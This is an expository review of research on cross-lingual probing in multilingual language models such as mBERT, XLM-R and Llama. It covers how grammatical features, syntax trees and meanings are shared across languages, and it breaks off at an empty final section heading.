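# Cross-lingual probing and shared representations in multilingual language models

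## What would it mean for a language model to share representations across languages?

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained on text in many languages. It shares representations across languages if, for example, the numbers it computes for the Spanish word *gatos* have something in common with those it computes for *cats*. Work since 2019 suggests that they usually do, although a network could in principle keep its languages apart. A simple classifier trained to detect a grammatical property from the network's internal states in English can often detect it in Spanish too, without training on any Spanish examples. Researchers call this cross-lingual probing, and they use it to find out how far a model processes different languages in the same way.

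Researchers give conflicting answers, partly because "shared" has several meanings. One team can correctly report that a model represents all languages in a common space, while another correctly reports that every layer of the same model separates text by language.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, mostly fragments of words, before a model receives it. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries in Llama 2 (2023) and 250,000 in the older XLM-R. Languages with the same alphabet share many tokens, and this can mislead a model. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on nine languages and asked it for the French equivalent of the German *irrtümlich* ("mistaken"). The model copied the opening token *irr* and completed it as *irréparable*, a French word with the wrong meaning.

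The model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, set out the rule for Llama 2. Each layer adds a correction to what was there before:

new vector = old vector + f(old vectors of this token and of all earlier tokens)

A token's hidden state is its vector at a given layer. The smallest Llama 2 has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so each state is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

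Early work used encoder models, in which each token's hidden state depends on the words on both sides of it. These models learn to predict tokens hidden during training. Multilingual BERT (mBERT), from Google, has 12 layers and was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. XLM-R followed in 2019 and covers 100 languages. Today's chatbots run on decoder models, which use only the preceding tokens and learn to predict the next one. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Aya 23, which was designed for 23 languages, are all decoders. Nearly all the evidence comes from models with public weights, because a probe needs access to the hidden states.

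Most of the text these models learn from has no translation beside it. mBERT was trained on separate Wikipedias, with no marker for the language of a page, and Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, point out that nothing in its training explicitly pushed translations towards similar states. Web text contains a little translation by accident. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a corpus of 240 billion tokens in English, German, Spanish and French. About 2% of the documents mixed two languages, and only 14% of those were translations, or roughly three in every thousand documents overall. But the developers of EuroLLM, which Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) study in *When Meanings Meet*, deliberately included translated text in its training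 data.

### Tools for looking inside

A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples, such as singular and plural nouns, and keep the language model frozen. If the probe succeeds, the property can be read along some direction in the hidden-state space, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

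Zero-shot probe transfer means fitting a probe on one language and testing it on another that it saw no examples of. An older test, fine-tuning, adjusts the whole model along with the classifier. Pires and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT to label parts of speech in Urdu, and it then labelled Hindi with 91% accuracy, although Urdu is written in Arabic script and Hindi in Devanagari. Accuracy was only 49% when they fine-tuned on English and tested on Japanese. Fine-tuning can create structure that wasn't there before, so probing a frozen model is a cleaner test of what the model already contains.

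Such comparisons need labels that mean the same thing in every language. Universal Dependencies (UD) is a family of treebanks, which are collections of sentences annotated by linguists. The linguists use one scheme for all languages to mark each word's part of speech, its grammatical features such as number and case, and the word it depends on. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) used UD trees in eleven languages and was the first to show that a probe for sentence structure transfers between languages. To compare meaning, researchers use parallel data, which consists of sentences paired with their translations. FLORES, the best-known parallel test set, contains the same sentences in 101 languages, and later editions have extended it.

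Two other tools don't need a trained classifier. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies a hidden state from the first run into the second, and observes how the output changes. This is a causal test, because if the second run's output shifts toward the first run's output, the later layers must have used something in the copied state.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large set, which it learns without labels. Each direction is called a "feature", and many features respond to something a person can name. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used autoencoders with 65,536 features each.

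### Five senses of "shared"

The claim that two languages share a representation of, say, grammatical number can mean any of the following, in rough order from weak to strong.

1. **Readable in each.** One probe reads number from English states and another probe reads it from Spanish states. Two models trained separately, one on each language, could pass this test.
2. **Same shape.** After a shift and a rotation, the Spanish states land on the English states of the same content. The tool for this is the Procrustes rotation, the orthogonal map that best carries one set of vectors onto a paired set. The researcher performs the rotation, though, and the model may contain nothing equivalent.
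3. **Same direction.** The direction that separates singular from plural in English separates them in Spanish as well, with no rotation.
4. **Same units or features.** A particular neuron or autoencoder feature responds to plurals in both languages. A feature is itself a direction, so this comes close to the previous sense. But the autoencoder chose the feature without seeing any labels, so the match does not depend on a probe that someone fitted for the purpose.
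5. **Interchangeable states.** A state from one language can take the place of the corresponding state in the other, and the model still computes the right answer.

Only interchangeability directly concerns how the model uses its states. In an example from Körner and colleagues, EuroLLM is translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. They overwrite the state at that word with an average of states from prompts that translate "mill" from Spanish into English and from Polish into Russian. The model then writes *moulin*, the French for "mill". Those prompts used neither French nor Estonian, so the transplanted state supplied a meaning that the model can express in a language the state did not come from.

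### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, with English singular nouns at (−1, 0) and English plural nouns at (1, 0). The English probe classifies a noun as plural if its first coordinate is above 0. Below are three possible arrangements of Spanish nouns, each with equal numbers of singulars and plurals.

| Case | Spanish singular | Spanish plural | Accuracy of English probe | AUROC | Accuracy after centring | Accuracy after centring and rotation |
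|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | (−1, 3) | (1, 3) | 100% | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| (b) | (2, 3) | (4, 3) | 50% | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| (c) | (0, 2) | (0, 4) | 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |

AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random plural above a random singular, so guessing gives 0.5. Centring means subtracting the language centroid, which is the mean of all the states in a language, from each of that language's states. The English centroid is already at (0, 0).

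In case (a) the probe transfers perfectly. A second probe that reads the other coordinate, with a threshold of 1.5, also separates the two languages perfectly. A Spanish plural lies at a distance of 1 from the Spanish centroid (0, 3) and about 3.2 from the English one, so sorting the states by nearest centroid would correctly show that they group by language, even though both languages encode number identically.

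In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and ran them through the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. In the first, middle and last layers, 98 or 99% of the sentences were closest to the centroid of their own language. Martins and Dunn see this as a challenge to the idea that some layers are language-agnostic. The result refutes the view that information about a sentence's language disappears in the middle of the model, but it leaves open whether the content of the sentences is laid out in the same way around each centroid.

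The probe's errors in case (b) come mostly from its threshold rather than from a lack of sharing. Both Spanish states lie to the right of 0, so the probe labels every Spanish noun plural and is right half the time. Every plural still scores higher than every singular. Subtracting the Spanish centroid, (3, 3), moves the nouns to (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the same positions as the English nouns.

XLM-R seems to be organised roughly this way. For each of 88 languages, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, found the subspace, or set of directions, along which the model's states vary most. After they centred each language's states on their mean, the average difference between two languages' subspaces in layers six to eleven was no greater than a five-degree rotation or a stretch by a factor of 1.6 would produce. Pires and colleagues had seen a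 cruder sign of the same structure in mBERT. When they added the average difference between German and English to an English sentence's vector, the nearest German vector was the correct translation more than half the time in all but the bottom layers. This is stronger evidence than the matching subspaces, because two languages can vary along the same directions even if those directions encode different things in each.

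In case (c), both Spanish states have a first coordinate of 0, so the English probe performs at chance. Centring moves them to (0, −1) and (0, 1) but does not help, because the Spanish states encode number on the second axis. A quarter turn clockwise then brings them to (−1, 0) and (1, 0), where the probe works. A quarter turn anticlockwise fits the two sets of points equally well, but the probe then labels every noun wrongly. Choosing between the rotations requires at least one known pair, a Spanish plural and its English counterpart. A good fit after rotation is therefore weak evidence of a shared representation unless the researcher tests the rotation on pairs not used to fit it.

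In the example, replacing the Spanish singular (−1, 3) of case (a) with the English plural (1, 0) gives later layers the wrong language along with the new grammatical number. A clean swap would change only the first coordinate, giving (1, 3), a Spanish plural. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, consider a general version of this arrangement, in which a state is the sum of a concept vector and a language vector at right angles to each other. The language vector can then change while the concept vector stays the same. Researchers call the concept vector the language-neutral component.

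### Interlingua and its rivals

An interlingua is a representation of meaning that belongs to no particular language and serves as an intermediate step between all of them. The term comes from machine translation. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models and proposes that a model translates by mapping the source sentence into a space of latent features and generating the target sentence from that space. Researchers have defended four views of how multilingual models work internally.

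- One neutral space: in the middle layers all languages meet in a space that favours none of them.
- A space centred on English: the languages do meet, but in a space that takes its shape from English or whichever language dominates the training text.
- Partial sharing: languages have some directions and mechanisms in common and keep others to themselves, and how much they share depends on the pair.
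- Organisation by surface form: script and spelling decide where a state lies, and abstract structure emerges gradually in deeper layers without ever merging into one space.

Only the neutral space is an interlingua in the full sense. It is hard to distinguish from a space centred on English, because hidden states from different languages could be interchangeable in either.

Wendler and colleagues did much to establish the English-centred picture by applying the unembedding to the middle layers of Llama 2, a technique known as the logit lens. When the model translated the French *fleur* into Chinese, the middle layers yielded "flower" before the last layers yielded the Chinese word. English made up 89.7% of the model's training text. Wendler and colleagues proposed a "concept space" closer to English than to other languages, but did not claim that the model translates into English first.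 Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) went further in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They steered models towards a chosen topic by adding a vector to the hidden states, and vectors computed from English text worked better than vectors computed from text in the language the model was writing.

However, English does not seem necessary for a common space. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained a small model on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Features that respond in every language were concentrated in its middle layers, as in their models trained with English. The logit lens is also biased toward English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same hidden states, and the raw logit lens gave much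 more weight to English than a method that looks at where the states lie. This bias weakens the evidence from the "flower" example but not the steering result, which does not use the lens.

Partial sharing has the widest support, but it is also the easiest view to support because it rules out only complete sharing and complete separation. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes languages' representations converging towards the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, though those of Japanese and Korean never converge fully. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a study of fifteen languages in four models, reports that grammatical mechanisms transfer better between languages with similar structure. In EuroLLM, a language's alignment with the common space depends on its share of the training text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment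 Without Joint Training* (2026) similarly summarizes the literature as describing a partly shared structure that allows for divergence.

The main evidence on surface form comes from Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026). In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, they rewrote Hindi and other languages in the Latin alphabet and compared which language-associated units responded before and after. The overlap (units in both sets divided by units in either) was typically below 0.3. Karne ran what looks like the same test on Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and found more overlap. Across Google's Gemma 3 models, the same sentence in the two scripts had an overlap of 0.58, against 0.28 for unrelated sentences, though the test used only 30 sets of sentences.

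Verma and colleagues counted only units selected for responding mainly to one language, where one would expect script to show up, whereas Karne counted every active feature. Serbian is also an easier case, because both its scripts are common in print, while a model will have been trained on far less Hindi in machine-generated Latin spelling. A model could well have separate units for each script as well as features that don't depend on script at all, and Verma and colleagues describe their models in roughly that way.

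## Does a probe trained in one language work in another?

A probe trained in one language usually works in another, though less well than a probe trained in the target language, and for some pairs of languages it barely works. When mBERT came out in 2018, it had already transferred well between languages on one task. In 2019 two teams tested it more widely by fine-tuning it on labelled text in one language and evaluating it in others.

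Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, fine-tuned the model on English and tested it on five tasks covering 38 other languages in total. In part-of-speech tagging, it averaged 84% accuracy, against 97% when they fine-tuned it separately in each language. The gap was larger in parsing, where the model must find the word that each word depends on. It averaged 71% when fine-tuned on English and 91% when fine-tuned in each language. The English-trained parser got 82.5% right in Swedish but only 36.6% in Japanese, although fine-tuning on Japanese gave 94%.

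Simple token matching could explain some of this. Pires and colleagues checked with named entities (people, places and organisations), which are often spelled the same across languages. They tested mBERT and an English-only BERT on every pair among 16 languages. The English model's score depended directly on how many tokens the entities in the two languages shared, and it was close to zero between different scripts. mBERT scored between 40 and 70% even for pairs that shared almost no tokens.

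### Syntax trees in eleven languages

Fine-tuning might have created the structure that carried over between languages, so Chi and colleagues kept mBERT frozen and fitted a structural probe, a method Hewitt and Manning developed for English in 2019. The probe is used to recover a sentence's whole syntax tree from the distances between hidden states.

In a dependency tree, the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The cat chased a mouse", "the" links to "cat", "a" links to "mouse", and both nouns link to "chased", so "the" and "a" are four links apart. The probe is a matrix B that turns each hidden state h, a list of 768 numbers, into a shorter vector Bh. The predicted distance between words i and j is the squared length of the difference:

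d_B(i, j) = ‖Bh_i − Bh_j‖²

Fitting the probe means choosing B so that these predictions come as close as possible to the true tree distances d_T. For a sentence of n words, the loss is

(1/n²) · Σ |d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of words, and the total loss adds this up over all sentences. Dividing by n² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating. The formula uses only differences between states in the same sentence, so anything a language adds equally to all its states cancels out. Two languages can have centroids far apart without any harm to the probe, and centring would change nothing.

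Chi and colleagues built a tree from the predicted distances by connecting all the words of a sentence with the set of links that had the smallest total distance. They then counted how many links matched the annotated tree, ignoring each link's direction and type. They also measured the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, which includes words far apart in the tree.

The test covered Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Farsi, Finnish, French, German, Indonesian, Latvian and Spanish, and included two baselines. The first was an untrained copy of mBERT, with random weights in every layer above the token vectors. Its probe was fitted and tested in the same language. The second baseline linked each word to the next. This gets three of the four links right in "The cat chased a mouse", so a probe can score fairly well without detecting any grammar.

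| Probe fitted on | Correct links, average | Distance correlation, average | Correct links, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target language | 76.8% | 0.824 | 66.3% |
| All eleven languages | 74.1% | 0.804 | 57.8% |
| The ten other languages | 70.4% | 0.786 | 51.3% |
| The best single other language | 68.5% | 0.777 | 51.1% |
| The target language, untrained network | 52.9% | 0.649 | 41.1% |
| No probe, each word linked to the next | 47.9% | 0.554 | 44.2% |

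A probe trained on the ten other languages achieved 70% of an in-language probe's improvement over the better baseline for each language. The seventh and eighth of mBERT's twelve layers gave the best results. Results stopped improving once B had about 64 to 128 rows, so the tree takes up a small part of the 768-dimensional space. Languages could share that part and still differ in most of the rest.

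Chi and colleagues also compared the subspaces by the average angle between them. For each target language, they ranked the source languages by angle and by how well their probes transferred. The rankings' average correlation was 0.78 when transfer was measured by correct links and 0.82 when it was measured by distances. According to a caption in the paper, each ranking includes the target language itself, which comes first in both. Without it, the averages would be about 0.71 and 0.76, which is still substantial. The angles are large, though, ranging from about 54 degrees for French and Spanish to 62 for Czech and Chinese, where 90 would mean no overlap. Some of this separation may come from directions that contribute little to the trees.

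Some French adjectives come before the noun and others after it, so French provided a test of whether a probe works on unfamiliar word order. Probes from languages such as English and German, where nearly all adjectives come first, found the right link for 84.3% of French adjectives before the noun and 86.2% of those after it. Probes from Farsi, Indonesian and Arabic, where most adjectives follow the noun, scored 86.6% and 88.1%. Both groups did slightly better on adjectives after the noun, so unfamiliar order does not seem to have reduced accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since an adjective usually stands next to its noun.

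Chi and colleagues subtracted each word's projected state from that of the word it depends on, and plotted the differences. The points formed clusters that mixed several languages and largely matched the categories of Universal Dependencies, such as subject and object, although the probe was not trained on those labels. Word order did affect the clusters, as adjectives that come before the noun were separate from those that come after it. Chi and colleagues relied on the plot and did not measure how well the clusters agree with the categories.

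### How far the result goes

The 68.5% for the best single source language overstates how well transfer would work in practice, because Chi and colleagues picked the best source for each target after seeing the scores. Picking it that way requires annotated trees in the target language. Always using English would have given an average of 65.6% in the other ten languages, compared with 68.9% for the best source in each.

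Ten source languages may also beat one because ten treebanks together contain more sentences than any one of them, rather than because the languages are varied. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2025), in *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense*, separated the two factors on a different task, deciding whether a word such as "date" has the same meaning in two sentences. They fine-tuned XLM-R on 8,750 examples, either all in English or from many languages other than the target. The model trained on English scored higher on all six test sets in German, French, Hindi and Chinese. The model trained on many languages had scored higher on some tests only when it had far more examples.

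Transfer failed most clearly for Chinese. No probe fitted on another single language found more than 51.1% of Chinese links, seven points above a baseline that links each word to the next, and fitting a probe on ten languages together did no better. Transfer from Chinese was just as poor. Probes fitted on Chinese averaged 53.7% in the other ten languages, slightly less than probes of the untrained network that were fitted and tested in the same language. Probes fitted on Arabic also fell below that level, at 51.9%. Yet transfer to Arabic was reasonable. The Czech probe found 68.6% of Arabic links, while the Arabic probe found 57.5% of Czech links. So poor transfer to a language does not necessarily mean that mBERT lacks structure there that another probe could find.

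Chi and colleagues acknowledge that shared tokens may have helped transfer between some language pairs, although pairs with very few shared tokens still showed some transfer. Their method also does not establish that mBERT uses the subspace.

### Grammaticality in newer models

Decoder models give a more mixed picture. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for a single direction that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, such as "These dogs likes to jump". They used a mass-mean probe, which needs no iterative fitting. It takes the mean state of the grammatical sentences, μ₁, and that of the ungrammatical ones, μ₀, and subtracts:

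θ = μ₁ − μ₀

After centring, the probe classifies a sentence with state x as grammatical if θ·x is above 0. For most sentences, x is the last layer's state at the final punctuation mark.

Ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable, so a probe for grammaticality could be detecting probability instead. Li and Kim tested this in English by fitting probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any of 25 models. They then tested English probes from the five models with the strongest results on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. They counted a probe as successful on a set of sentences if it outperformed probes fitted on shuffled labels by a significant margin of at least five points.

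In all five models, probes had fewer successes across languages than within them. The loss was marginal in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B but drastic in OLMo 7B and Qwen3 4B. Some English probes succeeded in every model, including the fifth, OLMo 2 7B. When Li and Kim fitted and tested probes for each pair of the six languages, many pairs worked, but which pairs worked depended on the model.

Li and Kim attribute the Llama results to training on explicitly multilingual text. That explanation fits the OLMo results, since OLMo's training text is mostly English, but Qwen3 was also trained on many languages, so multilingual training can't be enough. The direction is also fairly weak even at its best. Successful probes fitted within the other languages were right about 61% of the time, compared with 67% in English and 50% for guessing. One reason may be that the probes used the last layer. The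 syntax probes did best in the middle of mBERT, and Pires and colleagues found that matching translations by their states also became less accurate in its last few layers. A probe of the middle layers might transfer better in these models too.

### What predicts transfer?

Researchers have proposed differences in word order, script, vocabulary and amount of training text as explanations for why transfer works better between some languages than others. *AAdaM at SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024) mentions a 2023 survey by Philippy and colleagues, who found that earlier studies contradicted one another.

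Word order predicts well how a parser trained on English will score on other languages. Wu and Dredze list each language's word-order distance from English, which ranges from 0.06 for Norwegian to 0.49 for Japanese. The five nearest languages scored between 77 and 83%, and the six furthest between 37 and 54%. Across all 30 target languages, their figures give a correlation of −0.89 between distance and score. English uses the Latin alphabet and has borrowed thousands of Latin words, but Latin's word order is far from that of English, and it scored 48%, slightly below Hindi.

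However, matching word order does not reliably help by itself. Pires and colleagues divided languages into those that put the verb between subject and object, like English, and those that put it last, like Japanese, then averaged tagging accuracy over all pairs.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on verb-medial languages | Tested on verb-final languages |
|---|---|---|
| Verb-medial languages | 81.6% | 66.5% |
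| Verb-final languages | 64.0% | 64.2% |

Pires and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between languages with the same word order, but in their results this holds only for verb-medial languages. For verb-final targets, verb-final sources did slightly worse than the others. General similarity between languages would explain both results better than word order does, because the verb-medial languages in the sample are nearly all European and resemble one another in many ways, whereas the verb-final ones include Basque, Tamil, Turkish and Korean.

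Changing the script between training and testing can lower accuracy only modestly. Hindi and Urdu share most of their grammar and everyday vocabulary but are written in different scripts. Fine-tuning mBERT on Urdu rather than Hindi lowered its accuracy on Hindi by six points. But the model must have been pretrained on the language in the script used for testing. Pires and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on ordinary Hindi and English and tested it on sentences that mix the two. It tagged 87% of words correctly when the Hindi was in Devanagari, but only 50% when the same words were in Latin letters.

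The dispute over whether shared tokens help transfer is harder to settle. Wu and Dredze measured what share of the tokens in each target language's test data also occurred in the English training data. In four of the five tasks, this share correlated with transfer at above 0.5. Pires and colleagues had found almost no relationship for named entities, but Wu and Dredze's data for that task covered only four languages besides English, one of them Chinese, and always used English as the source. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) contrasts Wu and Dredze's correlation with an experiment by K and colleagues, in which token overlap had a negligible effect. An experiment that changes the overlap is better evidence on this point than a correlation across natural languages, because languages that share many tokens with English also tend to be related to it.

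Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *From Zero to Hero*, compared several predictors, again with English as the source. For tagging, parsing and named entities, they froze mBERT and XLM-R and trained only a classifier on top, which makes these tests close to probing. They fine-tuned the whole model for two tasks that depend more on meaning, inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and question answering. They measured typological distance with lang2vec, which describes each language with lists of numbers from the URIEL database. Separate lists cover syntax, sounds, language family and location, and the cosine between two languages' lists gives their similarity.

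Syntactic similarity to English correlated strongly with transfer in tagging and parsing. The amount of target-language text in the model's training data correlated very strongly with transfer in inference and question answering, and less strongly in the other three tasks. Lauscher and colleagues suggest that a model needs more text to learn meanings than to learn basic structure. Goworek and Dubossarsky's results on word senses fit this explanation, since the amount of training text predicted transfer there more strongly and consistently than syntactic similarity did.

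The scores for individual languages are messier than the correlations. XLM-R's parsing accuracy was about 7% in Chinese, 85 points lower than in English. mBERT lost only 44 points, although it was trained on much less text. XLM-R lost just 11 points on Chinese in natural language inference, so a general weakness in Chinese can't explain its parsing score. It also lost 80 points in Japanese parsing, but in Korean it did no worse than mBERT. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words and Korean does, so the most likely cause is the way XLM-R's tokenizer splits text. A regression on linguistic distance would attribute such an effect to differences between the languages. The results table also gives Hindi and Hebrew identical losses in all six rows that include both, which looks like a copying error. With so few languages, one wrong entry can noticeably change a correlation.

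The main difficulty is that the predictors are correlated. Languages that resemble English in syntax also tend to use its alphabet, share its vocabulary and have a lot of text online. Goworek and Dubossarsky found that syntactic similarity and amount of training text were highly correlated. Lauscher and colleagues had only 11 to 14 target languages per task, too few to separate the effects of such correlated predictors. In XLM-R, similarity in sounds was the best single predictor for every task except inference. XLM-R is trained only on text, so similar sounds are presumably a sign that languages are related or spoken near each other. Syntactic similarity may predict transfer partly for the same reason.

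More source languages would help, but they would also expose a limit of any distance measure. The distance between Czech and Arabic is the same in both directions, but the structural probe did eleven points better in one direction than in the other. Differences between treebanks in size, style and annotation may partly explain this, and no typological database records those.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by making an artificial language. *When is BERT Multilingual?* (2021) trained models on a real language and an altered version of it, to vary one property at a time. Transfer was sometimes poor when the two versions shared no tokens. It correlated strongly with how often a token's vector was nearest to that of its counterpart in the other version, at 0.94 for inference, 0.93 for named entity recognition and 0.89 for tagging. Transfer also improved when the training text for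 both languages came from the same domain, such as Wikipedia. The gain ranged from 2 points in question answering to 17 in named entity recognition.

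## Are gender, number, case and subject encoded the same way across languages?

Every language links words together and has something like nouns and verbs, but languages differ much more in number, gender and case. Chinese nouns usually have the same form in the singular and the plural. French and German both have grammatical gender, but the word for "sun" is masculine in French (*le soleil*) and feminine in German (*die Sonne*), and the German word for "girl" (*das Mädchen*) is neuter. Case, a change in a word's form that marks its role in the sentence, is nearly absent from English nouns, while Finnish has about fifteen cases.

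Researchers have found that multilingual models share a good deal of their encoding of these features across languages, most consistently for number. But a model has to keep some gender information separate for each language. The word for "sun" is feminine in German (*die Sonne*) and masculine in French (*le soleil*), so a model that merged French and German gender completely would put the wrong article before *Sonne*.

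### Subjects in nominative and ergative languages

Languages differ in what counts as a subject. The lawyer is a transitive subject in "The lawyer chased the dog", where the verb has an object, and an intransitive subject in "The lawyer laughed", where it has none. English treats the two alike, using "she" in both "she chased the dog" and "she laughed", but "her" for the object in "the dog chased her". Linguists call this system nominative.

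Ergative languages group the intransitive subject with the object instead. In Basque, "the man came" is *gizona etorri da*, and "the man saw the boy" is *gizonak mutila ikusi du*. The intransitive subject *gizona* has the same ending, *-a*, as the object *mutila*, while the transitive subject *gizonak* has the ergative ending *-ak*. Hindi and Urdu are split-ergative, meaning they follow this pattern in some sentences, mainly those about completed actions.

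In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) used the difference to test mBERT. For each of 24 languages, they collected the hidden states of 1,012 transitive subjects and 1,012 objects, the most the Basque treebank could supply. They left out pronouns and the subjects of passive sentences. For every language and layer, they trained a small neural network with 64 hidden units to tell subjects from objects. This classifier is more flexible than a linear probe, so its success does not imply that a single direction separates the two.

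In layers 7 to 10, the classifiers for most languages were more than 90% accurate on the language they were trained on. When Papadimitriou and colleagues tested the layer 10 classifiers on other languages, accuracy averaged 82.6% and exceeded 90% for several language pairs. English did not stand out as a training or test language.

Intransitive subjects were a harder test, because the training data contained none. Accusative and ergative case systems both distinguish transitive subjects from objects, so the training task was the same in Basque as in German. Classifiers trained on most languages labelled intransitive subjects mainly as subjects. Those trained on Basque, Hindi and Urdu were more likely to label them as objects, though not as consistently as a fully ergative system would require.

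The three languages' classifiers also labelled more intransitive subjects as objects in other languages, which lack the word endings that could explain this tendency within Basque. Those endings make a Basque intransitive subject look like an object. In a regression, the case system of the training language shifted the probability of a "subject" label by 0.11.

The result is evidence that mBERT's encoding of subjects is partly shared across languages and partly specific to each language's grammar. A classifier trained on Basque can separate subjects from objects in English, which it could not do if the two languages' encodings were unrelated. However, the position of the boundary between the two roles depends somewhat on the grammar of the training language. If the encodings were identical, training on Basque or on German would put the boundary in the same place.

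However, the evidence for the language-specific part is thin. Basque is the only fully ergative language in the sample, and Hindi and Urdu are so similar that they hardly count as separate cases. Results for Finnish and Estonian, which are nominative, also leaned somewhat towards "object". Papadimitriou and colleagues mention that Basque was difficult for the classifier to learn, and a less accurate classifier would mislabel more intransitive subjects for reasons unrelated to ergativity.

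The information that transfers is also partly semantic. The classifiers did not clearly favor either label for passive subjects, such as the lawyer in "The lawyer was chased by a cat", who is the grammatical subject but not the one doing the chasing. Nouns for people and animals were 16% more likely to be labeled "subject" than other nouns in the same role. Nouns in the nominative or ergative case were 15% more likely to get that label than nouns in other cases. People and animals tend to be the ones who act in any language, so mBERT's representations may partly encode, across languages, who typically does things to whom.

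Models have less opportunity to share a representation of the ergative case itself across languages. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) reports that models had the most trouble with this case in Georgian. Georgian uses the ergative only with certain verb forms, so it is rare in training text, and few other languages have a similar system that a model could transfer from.

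### Do languages use the same neurons?

Successful transfer shows that two languages' hidden states are arranged similarly, but not which parts of those states encode a grammatical category. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) examined individual neurons, the single numbers that make up a hidden state. It covered 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories in mBERT and two sizes of XLM-R.

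Their probe has to work with any subset of neurons. It predicts a value π, such as "plural", from a hidden state h by averaging over subsets C:

p(π | h) = Σ p(π | h, C) · p(C)

Every subset has the same prior probability p(C). A hidden state of 768 numbers has far too many subsets to sum over, so training uses a sample of them. Stańczak and colleagues then selected 50 neurons for each language and category, at each step adding the neuron that most improved the probe's predictions. They used different words for training and testing, so the probe could not succeed by memorising vocabulary.

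On average, two languages shared about ten of their 50 neurons (20%), whereas two random sets of 50 out of 768 would share about three. The table gives the proportion of language pairs whose overlap was significantly greater than chance, for seven of the categories.

| Category | mBERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 40% | 51% | 74% | 666 |
| Part of speech | 4% | 27% | 70% | 861 |
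| Gender | 15% | 32% | 19% | 378 |
| Person | 8% | 25% | 13% | 276 |
| Tense | 8% | 23% | 12% | 325 |
| Case | 10% | 18% | 17% | 300 |
| Mood | 0% | 7% | 5% | 105 |

Number is the most widely shared of these features in all three models. Most languages that mark it distinguish only singular and plural, and the distinction usually reflects a real difference in quantity. Overlap was generally lower for features with more possible values, which may help explain the low figures for case.

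Languages in the same genus, a close grouping such as the Baltic languages, tended to share more neurons than less closely related ones. For most categories, languages with similar syntax also shared more neurons. This correlation was highest for animacy, but nearly all the languages that mark it in this sample are Slavic, so their shared ancestry could explain this. The amount of training text in a language correlated very strongly with how many neurons it shared with other languages. Similarity and amount of text also predict how well probes transfer, so neuron overlap and transfer could both rise without the shared neurons causing the transfer.

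Stańczak and colleagues found less overlap in the large XLM-R than in the base version. They suggest that a small model has to reuse neurons across languages, while a larger one has room to separate them. Part of the decrease may come from the large model's hidden states having more dimensions. With 1,024 dimensions, two random sets of 50 share 2.4 on average, compared with 3.3 in the base version. However, the proportion of language pairs with significant overlap rose for number and part of speech, which together make up nearly half of all the comparisons.

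The overlap could also overstate or understate how much the languages share. A neuron that activates strongly for plurals in one language and weakly for plurals in another would count as shared, although a probe could not use it to transfer between them. But two languages can also share a direction that spreads over hundreds of neurons, and then the top 50 would be a somewhat arbitrary selection. Stańczak and colleagues also used only the last layer, whereas the subject classifiers did best in layers 7 to 10 of mBERT's twelve.

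*Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Schröter and Basirat, 2025) trained gender probes on mBERT's states in Arabic, Beja, Danish, German, Greek, Italian and Russian, and measured how much a probe from one language reduced uncertainty about the gender of nouns in another. The reduction was largest between languages with similar sets of genders, and language family mattered less.

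Some of that follows from the setup, because a probe trained on Italian, which has only masculine and feminine, cannot recognise a German neuter noun. Danish distinguishes common from neuter, so a probe trained on it cannot tell masculine from feminine. Schröter and Basirat also set negative scores to zero, which hides any cases where a probe trained on another language was worse than having no information about the noun.

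### Shared features in larger models

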